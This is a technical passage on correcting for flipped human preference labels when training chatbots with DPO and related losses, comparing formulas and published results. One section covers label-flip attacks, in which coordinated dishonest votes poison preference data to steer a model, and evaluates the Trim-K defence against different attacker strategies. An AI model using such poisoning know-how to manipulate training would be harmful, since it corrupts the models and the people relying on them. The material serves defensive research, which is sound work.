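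### When the size of the margin matters

A developer who uses a reward model only to pick the better of two answers needs just the order of their scores, so in theory the choice of loss matters little. The size of the margin matters when the developer reads $\sigma(z)$ as a probability, adds the score to other scores, or trains a chatbot to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting model.

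Uncorrected flips shrink the strongest preferences the most:

| Target judgements favouring A | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO or forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 2.06 | 1.42 | 4.60 |

Plain DPO keeps about 79% of the correct margin on the nearly even pair but only 45% on the nearly unanimous one. Multiplying every score by the same number can't fix this. A reward model trained on such labels would underweight a clear factual error relative to a slight preference for a friendlier tone.

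With DPO, the size of the margin can determine which response the chatbot is more likely to give. The margin measures how far training has shifted the odds between two responses, so the final odds also depend on the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes this point about IPO, a related loss whose target margin may be too small to overcome the starting model's preference for the worse response.

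For example, suppose the starting model is 10,000 times as likely to produce B as A, which can easily happen with long responses. With β at 0.1, a margin of $z$ multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{10z}$, which is about 2,600 for cDPO, 30,000 for plain DPO and a million for rDPO. After training with cDPO, B would still be about four times as likely as A, while the other two losses would make A more likely. A developer could get a similar result from cDPO by lowering β, but that would also let the model drift further from the starting model on every other pair.

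### How hard each label pushes

The gradient weight is how strongly one label pushes the margin towards the observed winner. For plain DPO it is $\sigma(-z)$, the probability that the model gives to the other response. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the weights of the other two DPO losses differ from this by a constant:

$$w_{\text{cDPO}} = \sigma(-z) - \varepsilon, \qquad w_{\text{rDPO}} = \sigma(-z) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

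Differentiating the forward loss gives a weight that changes shape:

$$w_{\text{forward}} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)}$$

| Model's margin for the observed winner | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (model strongly disagrees with the label) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
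| 3 (model strongly agrees with the label) | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

rDPO pushes harder than plain DPO on every label, including flipped ones, where the push is in the wrong direction. It still works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. At a margin of zero, its average push towards the right response is $0.63 \times (0.895-0.105)$, or 0.50, the same as plain DPO's on clean labels. With 10.5% of labels flipped, plain DPO's average push is 0.40.

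The cDPO weight becomes negative once the margin passes 2.14, where $\sigma(z)$ reaches 0.895. Beyond that point, training on a pair reduces its margin even when the model agrees with the label. This makes cDPO stable, since no pair can increase the margin without limit.

With forward correction, a label has almost no effect on training when the model gives it a very low probability, because a flip is then the most likely explanation under the model. This protects a good model from flipped labels, but it also makes a confidently wrong model slow to learn from correct ones. In DPO, every margin starts at zero, so labels have a substantial effect at the start of training.

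### More noise needs more data

Correcting for flips makes the result more sensitive to chance. For a given correct label, the variance that flips add to the rDPO loss on one pair is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,z^2$$

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded, but they calculate it before dividing the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$. After that division, the variance grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. Omitting the division keeps the minimum in the same place, but it shrinks the average gradient as well as the variation, so the labels are no more informative.

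They also prove a bound on how far the trained chatbot's average reward can fall short of the best possible. For a simplified class of models, and if the starting model's responses cover enough variety, the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of preference pairs. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as with clean labels.

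| Flip rate | Increase in the error bound | Pairs needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 times | 100 times |

The bound is too loose for deciding how many pairs to collect, but the ratio is a useful guide. Most of the extra data is needed because of the flips rather than rDPO. Anyone who estimates the target share from noisy votes has to divide by $1-2\varepsilon$, which magnifies the sampling error in the same way. At a flip rate of 40%, paying for better labels will often be cheaper than collecting 25 times as many noisy ones.

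### Why the rDPO loss can fall forever

The average rDPO loss has a sensible minimum when there are many labels for the same kind of pair, but the loss on a pair with only one label has no minimum. When the margin $z$ is large, $L$ is close to zero and $L'$ is close to $z$, so the rDPO loss is close to $-\varepsilon z/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When ε is 0.105, each further unit of margin lowers the loss by about 0.13, however large the margin already is.

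The plain DPO loss also keeps falling as the margin on a single pair grows, but its gradient weight shrinks towards zero. If each training step changed one pair's margin by exactly the gradient weight and left other pairs unchanged, then after 1,000 steps the margin would go from zero to about 7 with plain DPO or forward correction, 2.1 with cDPO, and 135 with rDPO.

A few more votes on the pair would not fix this. The average rDPO loss has a lower bound only if the share of labels favouring either response is at most $1-\varepsilon$, here 89.5%. If ten users vote on a pair where the target favours one response 80% of the time, there is about a 22% chance that at least nine of them choose the same response, putting the share above that limit.

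Product logs usually have one vote per pair. In practice, the margin is limited because the model treats similar pairs alike, so opposing updates from other pairs counteract the update from any one pair. A flexible model that trains on the same data several times can learn individual pairs, and then this limit no longer holds. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the parameters and the scores stay within fixed bounds.

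A developer who uses rDPO should therefore watch the margins as well as the loss, and stop training if the margins keep growing while accuracy on held-out pairs does not improve. Forward correction has the same optimum when data are plentiful, and it is safer because its loss can never fall below $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.11.

### Setting ε too high or too low

A developer never knows the flip rate ε exactly. The 600 expert judgements in the thumbs example put it between roughly 7% and 15%. The next table keeps the share of user labels favouring A at 73.7% and varies the assumed flip rate. The true rate is 10.5%, so the correct answer is 0.80.

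| Assumed flip rate | rDPO or forward correction | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 10.5% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 15% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 30% | No limit on the margin | 0.59 |

If the assumed rate is too low, rDPO corrects part of the noise and still does better than plain DPO. If it is too high, the model becomes overconfident, and above 26.3% the margin grows without limit because no target share could produce so many labels favouring A at that flip rate. Forward correction has the same problem, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

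As the assumed flip rate rises, the margin first becomes unbounded on the pairs with the clearest answers. If 95% of target judgements favour A, this happens once the assumed rate passes 14.5%, only four points above the true rate. If the target always favours A, any overestimate makes the margin unbounded. It's therefore safer to choose a value from the lower half of the confidence interval than the upper half. With cDPO, a wrong value does less damage, but every value above zero moves the answer further from 0.80.

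Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing results on held-back data. This works badly if the held-back labels also come from users, because the ordinary loss on those labels is lowest for a model that predicts 0.737, so the comparison would favour making no correction. Accuracy is a fairer measure under uniform noise, but it depends only on how the model orders the responses, so it can't show whether the margins are the right size. Expert labels provide better evidence about ε.

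Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) show in *To Smooth or Not?* how badly training can go when the flip rate is overestimated. They study negative label smoothing, which gives the opposite label a weight below zero. With two classes and uniform noise, this is exactly the rDPO formula applied to ordinary classification. They trained classifiers on Waveform, a standard two-class dataset, after flipping some of the labels. The table shows the average loss, with each smoothing setting converted to the flip rate for which it would be correct.

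| Assumed flip rate | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 10% | −37 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 20% | −333 | −28 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 30% | −97 | −61,893 | −95 | 0.19 |

When the assumed flip rate was correct, the rDPO training loss was close to the 0.18 for clean labels, as expected from the proof. When the assumed rate was too high, the loss fell far below zero. A strongly negative loss is therefore a useful sign that the assumed rate is too high.

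Overestimating the flip rate didn't always reduce accuracy. On Splice, another of the paper's datasets, with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 92.6% without correction to 93.9% with a correction set for 44% flips. A classifier can be far too confident and still choose the right class. That is less reassuring for a chatbot trained with DPO, because a large margin there means the model has moved far from the starting model.

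### Older work on noisy labels

rDPO adapts a correction that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues published in 2013 for classifiers with two classes. Nagarajan Natarajan, the first author, is also an author of the rDPO paper. In 2017, Patrini and colleagues extended the idea to many classes and named the two main approaches. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix, while forward correction multiplies the model's predictions by the matrix itself. For preference pairs with a uniform flip rate, backward correction is rDPO.

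In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) put label smoothing into the same framework and found that it adds what backward correction subtracts, so in theory it should make noise worse. They tested this on image datasets by replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.9% with no correction, up to 71.6% with smoothing, and up to 73.4% with forward correction.

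On the smaller CIFAR-100, the uncorrected model reached 57.1% accuracy. At mild settings, forward correction raised this to 61.3%, and smoothing raised it to 60.7% although it should have made things worse. Backward correction has the best guarantee of the three, but a mild setting lowered accuracy to 53.9%, and it beat the uncorrected model only at much stronger settings.

Lukasik and colleagues explain the benefit of smoothing as shrinkage. In a simple linear model, smoothing pulls the weights towards zero, so a few wrong labels can't move the boundary between classes as easily. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, stronger smoothing reduced how often the model reproduced the wrong training labels from 17.9% to 8.3%. cDPO could likewise make it harder for a chatbot to memorise individual flips, even though cDPO's optimum is further from the target.

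The experiment also casts doubt on the 0.800 predicted in theory for rDPO. Lukasik and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With the correction set to the true noise level, the error was 0.27 for backward correction, 0.17 for forward correction and 0.16 for smoothing, compared with 0.11 for no correction. A network that can memorise its training labels may become overconfident long before it reaches the theoretical optimum.

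Wei and colleagues found that the best approach depends on how much noise there is. On Splice with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was almost equal at 92.6% with no correction, 92.2% with smoothing and 92.6% with negative smoothing, with both kinds of smoothing set close to the true flip rate. At 40% flips, smoothing lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 76.0%, while negative smoothing raised it to 83.0%. On larger image datasets, negative smoothing often settled on poor solutions, so they also tried training with the ordinary loss first and then switching, and reported whichever version did better. A developer could likewise start with plain DPO and then switch to rDPO.

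These were classifiers with artificial noise, so the exact figures won't carry over to chatbots. But at a flip rate near 10%, the losses should differ only slightly in accuracy. Correcting for flips at that rate matters more for getting the size of the margins right.

### IPO, another conservative loss

Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, limits the margin without using ε. Its designers were concerned about pairs on which everyone agrees. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, DPO can then converge on a chatbot that always gives the same response, because nothing in the loss stops it from drifting. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. In the notation used here, and apart from a constant factor, it is

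$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \big(z-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

A label therefore pulls the margin towards one half from either side. If a share $q$ of labels favour A, the best margin for A is $q-\tfrac12$. In the example this is 0.237 with the noisy labels and 0.3 with clean ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring IPO: DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the penalty for drift, whereas IPO uses preference probabilities, which can't exceed one.

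Under IPO, uniform flips multiply every margin by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.79 here. Raising β has the same effect, so a developer can cancel the flips by lowering β by 21%. A developer who already tunes β may be correcting for uniform flips without knowing it.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also applies to IPO. Substituting the IPO loss into the rDPO formula gives $z^2 - z/(1-2\varepsilon) + \tfrac14$, which moves the target margin for a single label from 0.5 to 0.63. Unlike rDPO, this loss has a minimum on every pair, so the margin can't grow without bound. However, the margins are no longer Bradley-Terry scores, so $\sigma(z)$ is not the probability that a judge would prefer A.

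### The 2024 experiments with rDPO

The original test of rDPO used film reviews from IMDb. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, complete reviews from their first 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A sentiment classifier scored four completions of each opening, and the more positive completion in each pair was labeled better. They removed pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 of the rest for training, and flipped each label with 40% probability.

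They tried the losses both with DPO and with a separate reward model. The table shows the average sentiment score of the final model's reviews.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss (cDPO) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, unbiased loss (rDPO) | 0.99 | 0.94 |

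IPO scored 0.82 on the flipped labels. The researchers conclude that smoothing did not reduce the effect of the noise. That conclusion fits the DPO results, but with a separate reward model, smoothing recovered nearly half of the lost performance.

The test suited rDPO unusually well. The flip rate was far higher than most developers should accept, and the noise was exactly the kind the formula assumes. The target also never favoured the less positive review, so the ideal margin was infinite. With 40% flips, the best margin on such pairs is 0.41 for plain DPO and 0.08 for cDPO, so cDPO barely changes the starting model at the same β. The score measured only how positive the reviews were, so a model was not penalised however far it drifted. A task with honest disagreement or a penalty for drift would have been a harder test.

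The second experiment used HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy. They then trained plain DPO and cDPO on the same data, also setting cDPO's ε to 0.1. A language model compared each chatbot's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table shows how much training improved the win rate over the starting model.

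| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

rDPO came first with both models and cDPO last. The gap between rDPO and plain DPO was small for GPT-2, and the researchers give no margin of error for either model. They also tuned ε for rDPO and then used the same value for cDPO, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage. The best value of 0.1 is lower than the 20% or so of HH-RLHF labels that Wang and colleagues' reward models suggest are wrong. Errors in real data are not uniform, though, so the value that trains the best model need not equal the share of wrong labels.

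Neither experiment included forward correction. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it along with cDPO because both give a biased estimate of the clean loss. The bias matters much less for forward correction because, as Lukasik and colleagues note, it still has the same minimizer as the clean loss. Forward correction did well on images, so its absence is the main gap in these comparisons.

### Two formulas under one name

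Some later papers confuse rDPO with cDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines rDPO with the cDPO formula, including its plus sign, and describes rDPO as a form of label smoothing. In the paper's benchmark, the method labeled "rDPO" scored 47.8% with one Llama 3 model, compared with 46.8% for plain DPO. If the paper's code matches its formula, the 47.8% score is for cDPO.

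*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) contains a different error. It gives the correct rDPO formula but leaves out the reversal when extending it to a version of DPO that scores parts of a response. Both terms then contain the same loss $L$. Since $((1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L)/(1-2\varepsilon)=L$, the formula as printed does not correct for flipped labels.

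Software can cause the same confusion. PyTorch's DPO code has a "label_smoothing" setting that applies the cDPO formula. A developer who enters a measured flip rate there, expecting it to cancel the flips, will instead make the model less confident.

One calculation is enough to tell the formulas apart. With a margin of 3 and an ε of 0.105, the loss should be about −0.35 for rDPO, 0.36 for cDPO, 0.15 for forward correction and 0.05 for plain DPO.

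## Training losses for uneven or unknown noise

A single flip rate can be badly wrong for part of the data even when it is right overall. In the thumbs example, the pooled rate is 10.5%, but the rate is 1.3% on general questions and 60% on health questions. Forward correction with ε = 0.105 would correct for too much noise on the general questions. On the health questions, where most labels favour the worse answer, it would make the model prefer that answer slightly more strongly than plain DPO would. Some developers have no estimate of the rate. Several recent losses are meant to handle these cases by using the data to identify suspect labels.

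### Predicting a flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the forward loss but give each pair $i$ its own flip probability:

$$L_i = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(z_i) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-z_i)\big]$$

As before, $z_i$ is the model's margin for the observed winner. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two responses, their log probabilities under the model, and their implicit DPO scores. It uses the average and the absolute difference of each pair of values. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the chatbot.

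When the model has no preference between the responses, the gradient weight is $(1-2\varepsilon_i)/2$. A general question with a flip probability of 0.013 gets a weight of 0.49, close to the 0.50 of plain DPO. At a flip probability of 0.5, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, which pushes the model towards the response the user rejected. A health question with a flip probability of 0.6, for example, gets −0.10. If the expert set is too small to show that a rate is above one half, a developer could cap $\varepsilon_i$ at 0.5 to ignore such pairs without reversing them.

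If the flip probabilities are correct, the method learns the same preferences as it would from clean labels. Xu and colleagues also prove that the regression converges to the correct probabilities if the chatbot's preferences are already correct. Neither result shows that training will correct both the probabilities and the preferences when both start out wrong. A developer can avoid this circular dependence by fitting the regression to expert-judged pairs, to predict whether the user's label is reversed, and then holding it fixed while the chatbot trains.

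The choice of features also limits which kinds of error the regression can represent. The features include the size of the length gap between the two responses, but not which response is longer. The regression can therefore learn that users are unreliable on pairs of very unequal length, but not that they are wrong mainly when the shorter response is better. A developer who suspects a length bias should add a feature for whether the user chose the longer response.

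To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed some of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, and trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the altered data. They selected the pairs to reverse using a randomly initialised logistic model that took the same kinds of features as input, but they gave the learned regression only the lengths. The table shows how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

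| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flip probability per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The new loss did better with 40% of labels reversed than with 10%, which is suspicious. The researchers reversed every pair whose flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the errors followed a fixed rule, and more errors gave the regression more examples of it. Real users' errors are unlikely to be so regular. The new loss's advantage was also much smaller in the answers the models wrote. With 40% of labels reversed, a language-model judge preferred answers from the model trained with the new loss to the starting model's answers 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for plain DPO.

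### Doubting labels that the model contradicts

RW-DPO, from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each pair a reliability weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The loss is again the forward loss, with $1-w_i$ as the flip probability, plus a penalty for lowering the weight:

$$L_i = -\log\big[w_i\,\sigma(z_i) + (1-w_i)\,\sigma(-z_i)\big] + P(w_i)$$

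The weight depends on how strongly the model contradicts the label, so the method needs no features and no flip rate. The penalty is zero when $w_i$ is 1, grows as the weight falls, and then levels off. Without the penalty, the method could discount every label that the model contradicts.

Training starts with ordinary DPO. The method then divides every margin by a robust estimate of the spread of the margins. It lowers the weight of pairs whose scaled margin is below a negative cut-off, keeps the other weights at 1, trains again, and repeats. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for language models, the cut-off is −0.85. A pair with a scaled margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.66 on the first pass, and repeating the update at the same margin lowers it only to 0.64. Weights never fall below one half with these settings, so the method weakens suspect labels without reversing them.

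A single vote provides limited evidence about whether it is wrong, because a surprising vote may be honest disagreement. Suppose a flip is as likely as not and we know a pair's true margin $d$. Luo and colleagues show that even the best possible test then misclassifies the label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a margin of 1 and 5% for a margin of 3. Finding every flip among $n$ pairs requires margins of about $\log n$, or 10 for a dataset of 20,000, a margin at which careful judges would almost never disagree.

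Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also allow for ties. Their method standardises each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. From the result, $u_i$, it scores three explanations of the label:

$$\text{clean: } \log \pi_c + \frac{u_i}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{flipped: } \log \pi_f - \frac{u_i}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tied: } \log \pi_t - \frac{|u_i|}{\tau_2}$$

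The constants $\pi$ are starting weights, and the temperatures $\tau$ control how quickly the evidence overrides them. A softmax turns the scores into three shares. The loss for the pair is the sum of the ordinary loss, the reversed loss, and a tie loss, each weighted by its share. The tie loss, $\log(1+e^{|z_i|})$, is lowest when the margin is zero. The method behaves more like plain DPO early in training and whenever the evidence doesn't clearly favor one explanation.

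Because the method subtracts the average margin, it can put most of the mixture on "flipped" even when the model's ranking matches the label. For example, if the average margin and standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has a $u_i$ of −0.8. With equal starting weights and both temperatures at 1, 71% of the mixture then goes to "flipped". This may be why the method assigned an average share of 26.5% to flips when Cho and colleagues had reversed only 5% of the labels, and 47% when they had reversed 30%. Errors already in the data could account for some of the excess. RW-DPO doesn't subtract the average, so it lowers a weight only when the model ranks the other response higher.

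The tie share rises only slightly when people disagree. On MultiPref, it averaged 8.1% for pairs the annotators agreed on unanimously, 9.0% for pairs they disagreed on, and 10.0% for pairs most of them called ties.

An expert set could improve both methods. For PLC-DPO, it can supply the starting weights, which in the thumbs example would be 55% clean, 6.5% flipped and 38% tied. For RW-DPO, the developer can use it to check whether the cut-off is sensible, by measuring how often experts also reject the labels that the method flags as doubtful. If the method flags 15% of pairs, an expert set of 600 pairs would contain about 90 of them, enough to measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points.

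### What the win rates show

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods with cDPO and rDPO, and gave these older losses the true flip rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after reversing labels at random, with three runs at each flip rate. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means doing as well as that model.

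| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true rate | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true rate | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The older losses ranked as theory predicts. cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate because smoothing pulls the margins further towards zero. rDPO recovered most of the lost performance at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%, even though it was given the exact flip rate and the noise was the kind it assumes.

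The two newer methods' scores are less clear evidence that they find wrong labels. Both beat DPO even on the original labels, so part of their advantage is unrelated to the added flips. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. With 10% flips, roughly three in four of the labels it down-weighted had not been reversed. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates were just as good. Both methods also ranked clean test pairs slightly less accurately than plain DPO.

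The results therefore show that these losses prevent random flips from lowering this reward model's scores. They may do so partly by changing the chatbot's answers in some general way that the reward model scores higher. RW-DPO's apparent improvement as the flip rate rises is probably due to chance, since the standard deviation across the three runs at 30% was 2.9 points.

In tests by Cho and colleagues, the results depended on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO beat plain DPO 76.9% of the time when the same reward model judged and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged. Their main test with added flips used the same 80 prompts, with a smaller model and one run per setting. PLC-DPO won 66.9% of comparisons both with no added flips and with 5%, and 61.9% with 30%. On MT-Bench, the smaller model without added flips won only 42.5%.

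Their "rDPO" baseline fell to 26.9% when 30% of the labels were flipped, but it may not have used the actual rDPO loss. In describing the experiments, they credit the baseline to Park and colleagues, whose similarly named R-DPO penalises length and does not correct for flipped labels.

None of these language-model tests included forward correction with one measured rate. Luo and colleagues tested an equivalent method in simulations with a simple linear model. Under random flips, its average error was 0.385, compared with 0.381 for RW-DPO, 0.406 for rDPO and 0.632 for plain DPO. When flips depended on a feature of the pair, the error was 0.530 for forward correction and 0.526 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO had a clearer advantage on clean data, with an error of 0.178 compared with 0.311 for forward correction. A developer who has measured the flip rate may therefore gain little from estimating a weight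 for every pair.

### Leaving out a share of the data

SelectiveRM, the training method that Pan and colleagues tested alongside their Cleanlab estimates, needs to know how many labels are wrong but not which ones. It trains a reward model on labels for single responses and ignores those that conflict with its predictions for similar text. The method relies on optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of items. The cost of matching labelled item $i$ with the model's prediction for item $j$ is

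$$c_{ij} = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $e_i$ is a numerical representation of the text, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the predicted score, and $\ell$ measures the gap between the label and the score. A match is cheap when the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. The method has to match only a share $\kappa$ of the data, so it leaves out the most expensive items and trains on the rest.

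In the experiments, the best share to keep was about one minus the error rate. A developer can get the error rate directly from an expert set. If 25% of thumbs are wrong, as in the thumbs example, the developer would keep 75%.

Pan and colleagues added errors to three curated datasets and trained a small network on top of a frozen language model. On HelpSteer, the network trained with their method explained 31% of the variation in clean test labels, compared with 9% for ordinary training and 12% for forward correction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 77%, 64% and 67%. The frozen model was itself a reward model that had already been trained on human preferences, so texts close together in its representation probably had similar quality, which helps a method that relies on neighbouring texts to assess labels. The effect on chatbots was smaller. A Qwen model trained with the new reward model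 scored 0.745 on HarmBench, a safety test, up from 0.727 with ordinary training.

The method assumes that most labels on similar items are right, but this assumption fails on the health questions. Users upvoted 127 of the 200 health answers and downvoted 73. If the method treated the downvotes as exceptions and removed them all, it would lose 32 that correctly marked bad answers. Of the 127 remaining upvotes, 68 (54%) would be wrong, which is almost the same error rate as before. The data would also no longer contain any health answers labeled bad.

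ROPO also excludes data. Luo and colleagues write that it learns a weight for each pair while limiting how much of the data it keeps, and that it can discard a pair but not reverse its label. Its results vary widely. Cho and colleagues found it close to PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, but across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark it won 46.7% of comparisons with plain DPO, and 12.7% in the worst case. When Xu and colleagues reversed 30% of UltraFeedback labels according to the content of the pairs, ROPO's accuracy was 55.2%, about the same as plain DPO's.

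### Trimming against deliberate flips

A group of users could vote dishonestly to change what a chatbot learns. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the damage with a method called Trim-K. It removes the $K$ pairs whose reversal would do the most harm, without trying to identify which pairs were actually reversed.

The calculation is simple for a log-linear model, in which the log odds between two responses are a weighted sum of features. Let $v$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta\sigma(-z)v$ with the original label and $\beta\sigma(z)v$ with the reversed one. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, a reversal shifts the gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned. The developer can therefore rank all pairs by the length of $v$ before training. Soft-Trim-K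 keeps the top pairs but gives them small weights.

The guarantee applies to log-linear models and requires $K$ to be at least the number of reversed pairs. One way to choose $K$ from an expert set is to multiply the number of pairs by the upper end of the confidence interval for the flip rate. With an upper limit of 15% and 100,000 pairs, $K$ would be 15,000, so the defence would discard 15,000 pairs even though there may be no attack.

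In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues took 160,000 comparisons built from Reddit votes, treated the existing labels as clean, and reversed 30% of them. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives the same probabilities as one trained on the unreversed labels. When the attacker reversed the pairs with the largest impact, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But those are the pairs that Trim-K removes, so this is close to a best case. Against an attacker steering the model towards a chosen target, trimming lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when training with and without trimming both included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With fewer reversed labels, the information lost by trimming could outweigh the protection.

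Trim-K removes the pairs whose responses differ most. This is unhelpful for ordinary mistakes, because users probably find many of these pairs the easiest to judge.

### Adjusting the target margin

The method that Sun and colleagues propose, γ-PO, asks the model to prefer the observed winner by a target margin that varies from pair to pair:

$$L_i = -\log\sigma(z_i - \gamma_i)$$

Each pair's target $\gamma_i$ increases with its margin, so pairs with larger margins have more influence on training. A penalty keeps the targets from getting too far apart. The method assumes that a small margin indicates an unreliable label, and it doesn't use a flip rate. An expert set could be used only to test that assumption or to tune the strength of the penalty.

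A variable target does little to reduce the influence of a label that the model strongly contradicts. The gradient weight is $\sigma(\gamma_i - z_i)$, which is as large as in plain DPO even with a target of zero. Forward correction would give such a label much less weight.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no starting model for comparison and already uses a fixed target margin. They used training pairs labelled by a reward model and reversed some of the labels at random. The table gives the average score on two benchmarks for a Mistral model.

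| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| SimPO with variable targets | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |

Variable targets gave a higher score at every flip rate, but the advantage fell from 2.1 points without flips to 1.4 and 1.6 points with them. The method seems to be a modest general improvement, not a defence against noise. Cho and colleagues, however, found no general improvement, since the method won 49.7% of comparisons with plain DPO across their 57 combinations.

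Dr. DPO, another general safeguard, trains against a worst-case mixture of errors instead of estimating which labels are wrong. It won 50.3% of the same comparisons. With 30% of labels flipped at random, it won 33.8% of comparisons on the Vicuna prompts.

### Random flips and shared mistakes

Reward models can tolerate many randomly flipped labels without a special training loss. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels in four preference datasets, including one of Chatbot Arena votes, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and those trained on Arena votes kept 92% to 95%. At the low end, a model whose best accuracy was 65% would fall to 51%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

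As theory predicts for random flips, the models became less confident but mostly kept the same preferences. The same number of errors does far more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose users are always right on 60% of pairs and wrong three times out of four on the other 40%. The overall flip rate is again 30%. A model that learns the majority view on each kind of pair is wrong on 40% of pairs, whereas with random flips it would be right on all of them.

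Experiments by Xu and colleagues show this happening. Plain DPO was 98.9% accurate on one dataset without added errors. Its accuracy fell to 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% as they reversed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels according to their content. The drop in percentage points roughly matched the percentage of labels reversed, as we would expect if the model had learned the rule behind the errors.

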